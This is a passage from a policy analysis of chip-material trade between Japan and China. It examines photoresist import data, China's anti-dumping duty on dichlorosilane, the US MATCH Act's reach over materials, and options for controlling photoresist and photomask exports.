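The customs total for the first quarter is 5,075 tonnes, about 46 times the figure in the story. Total photoresist imports from Japan clearly did not collapse. The Taiwanese outlet i-Media (2026), in *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」*, also checked the customs data and found a slight rise on the previous year. But it gave a total of 21,100 tonnes for January to May, while Shi's monthly figures add up to 8,924. The two articles can't both be right about the same data, so the exact level of imports is uncertain.

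The totals can't rule out a halt in ArF resist shipments, because the customs category covers much more than advanced resist for chips. Shi puts China's whole market for chip resist at $771 million in 2024. That would buy roughly 5,100 tonnes a year at about $150 a kilogram, the average price South Korea paid for Japanese resist in 2018. Shi's customs figures imply imports from Japan alone of more than 21,000 tonnes a year, so the category must include a lot of cheaper resist, probably for displays and circuit boards.

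ArF resist is a very small part of that weight. A large advanced fab might use 3,000 litres a month, or about three tonnes, so ten would use 30 tonnes, less than 2 percent of average monthly imports. Total imports rose by 463 tonnes between February and March. If Japanese companies had stopped all sales of ArF resist, nobody could have seen it in these totals.

Japanese export statistics have the same weakness, since the most advanced resist is a tiny part of their customs category too. Average prices would reveal more than tonnages, as they did when Samsung turned to Belgium for EUV resist in 2019. A halt in ArF resist sales to China should lower the average price of China's resist imports, but neither Shi nor i-Media gives import values.

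i-Media nevertheless argued that a halt was hidden in the totals. It said new ArF orders had fallen almost to zero and that the little still arriving came from old ones. But the customs data don't list ArF resist separately and can't distinguish old orders from new.

i-Media also said that Japan had added ArF and EUV resist to its control list in November 2025 and lengthened licensing from 30 days to 90. This is doubtful, because EUV resist had already been on the list for years, and the same article says elsewhere that photoresist was not under embargo. i-Media also has TOK lengthening the approval time for i-line and KrF resist, although METI, not the supplier, decides on export licences.

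The suppliers' results should offer another test, because a halt to new orders should eventually reduce TOK's sales in China, which had been growing. TOK, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm are listed companies, so they would be expected to warn investors before giving up a major market. Shi found no such announcement on the four companies' websites and no coverage in the Japanese trade press.

A long halt should also have damaged Chinese production. In some versions of the story, no ArF resist had arrived for five months. Resist spoils within months, and Chinese companies could not have replaced the missing imports. Nata, which Shi describes as the only Chinese company selling immersion resist for 28 nm chips in commercial volumes, earned only a little over 20 million yuan ($3 million) a year from photoresist. After five months without imports, advanced fabs would have been cutting output, yet none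 of the articles names a fab that did.

There is therefore strong evidence that total imports did not collapse, and fairly strong evidence that ArF sales did not stop completely. Japan had also not announced a ban, and Shi cites a report that the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, denied one in December 2025. Individual suppliers may still have delayed or reduced ArF deliveries to particular fabs, for commercial reasons or at the government's informal request.

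### Japan's controls on photoresist technology

Japan did tighten control over the knowledge needed to make resist. *日本新增5项对华出口管制，中国产业界这次还怕吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes a scheme that began in 2024. Japanese companies must report to METI and wait at least 30 days before they transfer certain technologies to a foreign manufacturer, a joint venture or even their own subsidiary abroad. If METI sees a risk, it can require them to apply for a licence.

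The scheme covers photoresist technology but does not limit sales of finished photoresist. A Japanese company can keep shipping resist to a Chinese fab, but it would have to consult METI before teaching a Chinese partner to make it. This approach protects Japan's technical lead without giving up the sales, and it suits a government more worried about Chinese competitors than about what Chinese fabs produce. On 16 August 2026 METI added five more technologies to the scheme, including those for permanent magnets and solder resist, a protective coating for circuit boards that is unrelated to lithography.

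### China's duty on dichlorosilane

Dichlorosilane, or DCS, is a toxic, flammable gas made of silicon, hydrogen and chlorine. A deposition tool feeds it over hot wafers, where it breaks down and leaves its silicon behind as a film. If the tool adds ammonia, the film is silicon nitride, a hard insulator:

3 SiH₂Cl₂ + 4 NH₃ → Si₃N₄ + 6 HCl + 6 H₂

With other gases or conditions, DCS forms films of silicon or silicon oxide. Fabs use these films in logic, memory and analogue chips, so the gas is not specific to advanced nodes.

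China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *关于原产于日本的进口二氯二氢硅反倾销调查的初步裁定*, its preliminary ruling, gives unusually detailed figures for the trade in a single chip material.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand (tonnes) | 333 | 340 | 446 | 245 |
| Imports from Japan (tonnes) | 265 | 237 | 293 | 146 |
| Japan's share of the Chinese market | 80% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
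| Chinese output (tonnes) | 19 | 98 | 140 | 74 |
| Price of Japanese DCS in China (yuan per kg) | 323 | 245 | 223 | 220 |

Chinese output of dichlorosilane (DCS) rose more than sevenfold in two years, although Japan had not restricted exports of the gas. Chinese fabs may therefore stop buying a material from Japan even if it is left uncontrolled. But DCS is a much simpler product than photoresist, and Chinese producers can make it by purifying a by-product of polysilicon manufacture.

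Tangshan Sanfu Electronic Materials, the company that asked for the investigation, had far more capacity than it had customers for. The ministry published the company's figures only as ranges and index numbers, but they imply that the company made 10 to 12 tonnes in 2022, using between 1.4 and 2.4 percent of its capacity. The plant could therefore make roughly 400 to 800 tonnes a year. China used 446 tonnes in 2024, so this plant might have been able to supply most of the country if fabs accepted its gas.

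Many buyers were reluctant to use Sanfu's DCS. It was always cheaper than the Japanese product, but its share of the Chinese market was only 13 to 18 percent in the first half of 2025. Shin-Etsu and the Japanese arm of the gas company Air Liquide told the ministry that their DCS was of higher quality, was used to make advanced chips and had passed customers' tests. The ministry rejected this argument because the companies had supplied no proof and admitted that they didn't know what their customers made with the gas. It added that several fabs bought from both Chinese and Japanese suppliers.

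Two large suppliers admitted they did not know which chips their gas went into, even though that information would have helped their case. This may also help explain why governments might hesitate to control common gases by end use.

### How the ministry arrived at 99.2 percent

Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, usually the price at home. The ministry calculated a dumping margin of 99.2 percent for Shin-Etsu and 80.8 percent for Denal Silane, an affiliate of Air Liquide Japan. It applied the 99.2 percent rate to all other Japanese suppliers.

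These percentages are weak evidence of what the companies charged. Shin-Etsu did not submit its domestic prices or its costs, so the ministry relied on Sanfu's evidence. For Denal Silane, the ministry used the companies' own Japanese sales but left out those made below cost, which raised the normal value. It took the export price from Sanfu's evidence because Air Liquide's Chinese affiliate had not documented its resales. The ministry turned down Air Liquide Japan's request for a hearing before the ruling.

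The Japanese gas cost more than the Chinese gas, but the ministry argued that falling Japanese prices had held down Chinese ones. Customers used the Japanese price as a benchmark and told Sanfu that they would not buy unless it charged less.

### Domestic confidence or pressure on Tokyo

The duty may reflect confidence in domestic supply. The Chinese government chose a gas that Chinese companies already made, and a large plant for making it stood mostly idle. Li (2026) expected the duty to speed up the move to domestic suppliers (*China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*). The duty gives fabs much the same incentive to switch as a Japanese export ban would, but without a sudden shortage, because they can keep importing at a higher price while they test the Chinese gas.

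The cost to the fabs is also modest. Japanese DCS sold in China in 2024 was worth about 65 million yuan, or $9 million. Even if fabs bought the same amount and paid the full deposit on it, the extra cost across the whole industry would be at most about $9 million a year. The greater risk is switching too quickly to a gas that lowers the share of working chips on each wafer.

Jiji Press' *China Imposes Antidumping Measure on Chip Material from Japan* (2026) reports a different interpretation, that the duty was part of a campaign to pressure Japan. The timing supports this, because the ministry opened the case the day after it banned dual-use exports. According to Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson gave a purely commercial explanation, saying that domestic industry had requested the investigation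 and that it followed World Trade Organization rules. Sanfu did file its request on 8 December 2025, about a month after Takaichi's remark, but it may have begun preparing earlier, since anti-dumping cases need years of market data.

The two explanations are compatible. A government looking for ways to punish Japan would naturally start with a product it could replace, and during a dispute officials would be more willing to grant a company the protection it wanted. But $9 million in sales is too little to change Japanese policy by itself. The measure works better as a warning, particularly to Shin-Etsu, which also sells photoresist to China. Beijing has placed no such duty on Japanese ArF resist, which Chinese fabs would find much harder to replace.

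### Chinese inputs that Japanese materials makers need

Chinese export controls can hurt Japanese materials makers more than this duty does. Since 2023, China has placed dual-use controls on minerals including gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony, tungsten, molybdenum, indium and seven rare earths, according to Japan's trade promotion agency (JETRO, 2026). Chinese trade data later showed that exports of various rare earths and rare metals to Japan had stalled, mainly those related to defence, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

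Tungsten has the clearest link to chipmaking. Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride gas to deposit the metal that connects the layers of a chip. Shi's *日本停产六氟化钨反转？* (2026) reports that two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, make about a quarter of the world's supply and get nearly all their raw material from China. Chinese exports of high-purity tungsten powder to Japan were zero from February to April 2026, and the Japanese producers warned customers that supplies might be interrupted.

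Rumours also exaggerated this shortage. A Korean trade publication reported that Japanese suppliers were preparing to cut output in the second half of the year. English-language outlets reported this as a permanent shutdown from July, and Chinese social media posts added a date for the last shipment. Kanto Denka told investors on 8 June that it could still obtain tungsten, including recycled material and supplies from other countries, and would not have to stop production.

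China was again putting pressure on a product that its own companies could supply. Chinese producers sell tungsten hexafluoride for 60 to 70 percent of the Japanese price, according to Shi, and already supply TSMC and the American memory maker Micron. If Japanese output falls, Chinese producers will probably get some of the lost business.

Other materials makers depend on Chinese supply to different degrees. Japanese companies hold 96 percent of the world market for gallium nitride substrates, by the Japanese government's figures, and China produces nearly all primary gallium. Japanese refiners of hydrogen fluoride also rely on Chinese raw material. EUV mask blanks contain molybdenum, but in films so thin that a small stock should last for years.

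Photoresist makers are less exposed, because resist is mostly organic chemicals and none of the minerals on JETRO's list is a main ingredient. China can still put pressure on some of these companies through their other businesses. Shin-Etsu also makes rare-earth magnets, and it built a recycling plant in Vietnam to reduce its dependence on Chinese supply after China cut off rare earths in 2010. TOK specialises in resist and related chemicals, so it has fewer other businesses for China to target.

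### Retaliation without a Japanese materials ban

In 2024, Japanese officials had reason to think that China might respond to further chip controls by cutting off Japan's supply of Chinese minerals. By mid-2026 China had restricted those minerals anyway, over a remark about Taiwan, even though Japan was selling ArF resist freely. Fear of retaliation is now a weaker reason for Japan to leave materials uncontrolled, because China is already punishing it and it has less to lose.

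Japan still has something to lose, because China can tighten its restrictions further. China's January ban was aimed at military uses, and its foreign ministry said in June that normal trade would not suffer. Japanese carmakers and electronics companies would be hit much harder if China refused them minerals for civilian products. A Chinese online columnist quoted by Asia Times predicted a complete rare earth ban if Japan stopped selling photoresist.

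Japan's response was cautious. It protested, sought help from the G7 and budgeted money to find other sources of minerals. When the duty on dichlorosilane took effect, Kihara promised only to "respond appropriately". Japan announced no restriction on resist sales, even though it had the legal power to impose one and China had given it a pretext. That restraint is hard to attribute to American law or to the difficulty of tracking chemicals, because the decision was entirely Japan's and a handful of Japanese companies make most of the resist. It could equally reflect a wish to protect those companies' sales or a decision to keep the threat of a cut-off in reserve.

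## 2026: proposals in Congress and how far they reach materials

Japan decided on its own not to restrict photoresist sales during its dispute with China. In the same months, members of the US Congress were trying to give allied governments less choice about chip controls. Their bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would give allies a deadline to match American controls. If an ally missed it, the Commerce Department would have to restrict exports by that ally's companies. The bill mainly covers tools and components, but one of its definitions may be broad enough to include Japanese photoresist.

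### Why reformers started with components and servicing

By late 2025, advocates of tighter controls were focusing on parts and repairs for chipmaking tools. In testimony to Congress that November, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, put components and servicing ahead of materials. The MATCH Act has the same priorities.

Components matter because Chinese toolmakers still buy many of them abroad. A foreign company barred from selling an etching machine to a Chinese fab may still be able to sell parts to a Chinese company that builds a competing machine. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version of the bill prepared for a U.S. House committee in April, states that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components. It directs officials to consider electrostatic chucks, deep ultraviolet light sources, optics,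 lasers and the radio-frequency generators used in some tools.

Servicing matters because Chinese fabs already own many foreign machines. Khan noted in 2021 that these machines would wear out sooner without it. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and "process adjustments" as well as repairs. Officials already regulate the companies involved, and American law can apply to many spare parts.

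These are good reasons to start with components and servicing, but not to leave materials out, and the bill gives no reason for doing so. Under its test, a product is a chokepoint if no "country of concern", a group that includes China, makes a comparable one in high volume. That would favour including ArF resist, because Chinese companies sell almost none, though they already sell many etching tools. But the bill applies the test only to equipment and components.

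### The letters about Hua Hong

In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters to American toolmakers halting shipments of tools and what it called "other materials" to two facilities of the chipmaker Hua Hong.

The department keeps such letters private, so it is unclear what the phrase includes. It could mean chemicals, gases and wafers, or only the parts and supplies that toolmakers sell with their machines. The second reading is more likely, because the known recipients were toolmakers.

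Even on the broader reading, the letters would have changed little for American chemicals if the two facilities made advanced chips, because suppliers already needed a licence to serve such fabs. The letters would mainly have removed doubt about whether the two facilities counted as advanced fabs. Like the earlier letters about SMIC South, they could not stop a Japanese company from shipping its own resist.

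### Three versions of the MATCH Act

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dates from late March. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, offered the committee substitute in April. In June he proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

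All three versions contain two controls. The countrywide control would stop sales of certain goods to almost any buyer in China. The facility control would stop a much wider range of goods from reaching particular fabs and toolmakers. Both would exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China.

| | Original bill | April substitute | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
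| Licensing policy | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Materials in the minimum countrywide list | Those that already need a licence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, with many of their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where already restricted | Same as April |
| Goods barred from key facilities | All "applicable items" | All "applicable items" | All "applicable items" |

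(CXMT is a memory chipmaker. The later texts identify it, YMTC and SMIC through an earlier law that limits federal purchases of their chips.)

The original bill's minimum list covers equipment, materials and software that already need a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". EUV resist needs a licence for China, but ArF resist does not. However, the countries of concern also include Iran and North Korea, and American exporters need a licence to send even ArF resist there. Read literally, the clause could therefore have put ArF resist under a countrywide ban in China too, though the drafters probably meant only goods that already needed a licence for China.

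The substitute removed the word without explanation. Its countrywide list covers only entries in category 3B and equipment, software and parts that already face a presumption of denial. The June text keeps only the 3B entries. Chemicals and wafers are in category 3C, so the list doesn't cover them. It probably does cover EUV mask blanks, which are in 3B001, but Chinese fabs have little use for them.

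The June amendment also corrected a drafting problem in the April substitute, where one clause required allies to license "all applicable items" without saying who the buyers were. The amendment limits that requirement to goods going to key facilities.

### Could the bill stop Japanese resist reaching SMIC?

Suppose a Japanese company ships ArF immersion resist from Japan to a SMIC fab that makes 7 nm chips. The countrywide control would not apply, because resist is neither equipment nor a component of equipment. But the fab would clearly be a key facility, both because it makes advanced chips and because it belongs to SMIC, which was already on the Entity List. Some of SMIC's older fabs would probably count too, so officials would not always have to find out which node a fab makes.

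The outcome then depends on whether the resist is an "applicable item". The bill defines this as any item that "is or can be made subject to" the American export rules, and gives three examples of foreign goods that qualify:

- **Goods made with American technology:** these include goods from a plant whose major components are the direct product of American software or technology.
- **Goods with controlled American content:** any amount above zero is enough.
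- **Goods containing chips:** the bill presumes that American technology, software or equipment helped to make the chips.

Resist contains no chips and probably no controlled American content, so the controls could cover it only through its link to American technology. BIS's 2022 rule for 28 Chinese organisations counts only certain fields of technology, but the MATCH Act refers to any software or technology subject to the EAR. If a resist plant relies on a major piece of equipment designed with American technology, its resist might be covered.

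The American government would first ask Japan to control these shipments itself. To satisfy the bill, Japan would have to require licenses for all applicable items bound for key facilities, with a presumption of denial, or adopt controls with the same practical effect. If officials counted resist as an applicable item, matching every American control on tools would not be enough. If Japan left resist out, the Commerce Department would have to claim authority over Japanese resist and prohibit its export to SMIC.

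That reading is plausible, but the resist could still escape the controls in several ways. The words "can be made subject to" leave much to the department's judgement, and officials who did not want a fight with Tokyo could decide that a particular resist had no American link. The resist maker might also replace the American equipment in its plant. And under a clause near the end of the bill, nothing in it directs officials to impose unilateral controls that allied controls don't match in practice. That clause is hard to reconcile with the order to act when allies refuse, and officials could cite it to justify delay.

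The bill also covers fewer countries than a resist control would need. It defines an "allied supplier country" as one that makes key chipmaking equipment or components, so the controls on allied exports would not cover resist from a plant in a country that makes neither. The order to the Commerce Department also refers to exports and re-exports to key facilities but not to sales within China, so a Japanese-owned resist plant in China might be able to keep supplying SMIC.

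Another detail suggests that the drafters were not thinking about chemicals. When the department extended its controls, it would have to send letters explaining them to the heads of companies that make key equipment and components, but not to resist makers.

The deadline would be less of a problem for a control on resist than for one on tools. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension. Chinese fabs could stockpile machines in those months, a risk acknowledged in the bill, but they could not stockpile resist. They could, however, use the time to test Chinese resist.

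### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors want allied toolmakers to face the same limits as American ones. The bill refers to a "level global playing field" and prohibits extending the deadline if that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. In 2024, American toolmakers had asked for this kind of pressure on their Japanese and Dutch rivals.

The Dutch government has objected most openly. In November 2026 it said the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Later that month it argued that the bill went too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress about the bill, and the cabinet decided to send its own letter (Nieuws.nl, 2026,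 *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*).

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The leading Japanese resist makers sell far less than that in China each year. The Dutch government's main objection, though, is that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, has also said that allies should agree on export restrictions together.

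Japan's position is less clear. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) lists Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill could affect, but reports no statement from the Japanese government and does not mention resist makers. Japan would have the same objection in principle as the Netherlands, and an extra reason to worry about the definition of applicable items, because it exports both the tools and many of the materials that advanced fabs need.

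Beijing objected in July when members of Congress moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, every year for more than half a century. Sponsors often attach other measures to it because it is so likely to become law. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

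The MATCH Act seemed close to inclusion on 3 December, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export control bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. On 8 December, IO+ reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to spend the next two days in Washington arguing against it.

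House Republicans published the text of the combined defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December. RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported the next day that the bill would cap sales of certain chips to China at half the amount sold to end users in the United States and bar licences for the most advanced chips. The agency did not mention chipmaking tools, but its report was short and covered only chips, so the omission is weak evidence that negotiators had dropped the MATCH Act.

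If Congress takes up the bill again in 2027, materials could easily drop out of it. The definition of applicable items is one of the broadest parts of the text, and narrowing it would be an obvious way to address Gallego's complaint. Sponsors who care mainly about tools could accept that change without giving up much.

### Four ways to control materials

Congress or allied governments could also write a control specifically for materials. The table sets out four possible designs.

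| Design | Governments that would have to act | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict ArF immersion resist throughout China | Japan, South Korea and the United States | Khan in 2021; SemiAnalysis in 2023, for all DUV resist |
| Deny materials to named fabs | Japan for most resist; other suppliers' governments for other materials | The MATCH Act's sponsors, for "applicable items" |
| Restrict photomasks and mask blanks | For masks, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Khan, for masks; Patel and colleagues listed both as options |
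| License resist sales and require reports on volumes | Japan could start alone | Nobody in the policy proposals discussed here |

In 2024, American officials also asked Japan for limits on photoresist, but reports of the request don't show which of the first two designs they wanted.

Governments could restrict ArF immersion resist by raising the wavelength limit in the existing resist entry to include 193 nm. But dry and immersion lithography both use that wavelength, so the change would cover both kinds of resist. To restrict only immersion resist, regulators would need to specify another property, such as how well the resist keeps its chemicals from leaking into the water. Either version would also affect ordinary chips, and South Korean suppliers could defeat it by taking over the business that Japan gave up.

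METI could begin by denying materials to a handful of named fabs, such as SMIC South. The main weakness is that SMIC could order extra resist for an older fab and move it to a named one. Naming every SMIC fab would make this harder, but would also disrupt more of SMIC's ordinary production and cost Japanese suppliers more sales.

**Restricting photomasks and blanks.** Export controls on photomasks would mainly delay new chip designs, because a fab could keep making its existing chips with the masks it already had. That delay could still matter for AI, where companies replace their chips often, but a large chipmaker with its own mask shop would not need to buy finished masks. Governments would therefore also have to control the blanks that masks are made from, and Chinese buyers could stockpile those before the control took effect. Khan also wanted controls on the machines that write masks.

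METI could require a licence for ArF resist but normally grant it, on condition that suppliers report how much each fab buys. Customers would have to declare their monthly wafer output and the kinds of chip they make, so that officials could compare those declarations with the resist purchases.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a comparison might reveal. Suppose a fab declares 40,000 wafers a month of older chips, each with ten coats of ArF resist at 2 millilitres a coat. It should use 800 litres. If it secretly switches 5,000 of those wafers to 7 nm production with 30 coats each, it will need:

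(35,000 × 10 × 2 ml) + (5,000 × 30 × 2 ml) = 1,000 litres

Its orders would rise by 25 percent even though its total output had not changed. This could help with the problem SemiAnalysis raised in 2023, that foreign governments can't see when a fab switches its scanners to advanced chips.

A fab could defeat the check by exaggerating its needs from the start or by spreading its orders across several sites. Beijing might also forbid Chinese companies from sharing production figures with a foreign ministry. The licence requirement alone could push fabs towards Chinese suppliers.

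Japan could at least begin without South Korea's agreement. Its companies could keep their customers, and METI would learn how much resist the advanced fabs depend on before having to decide whether to cut off their supply.
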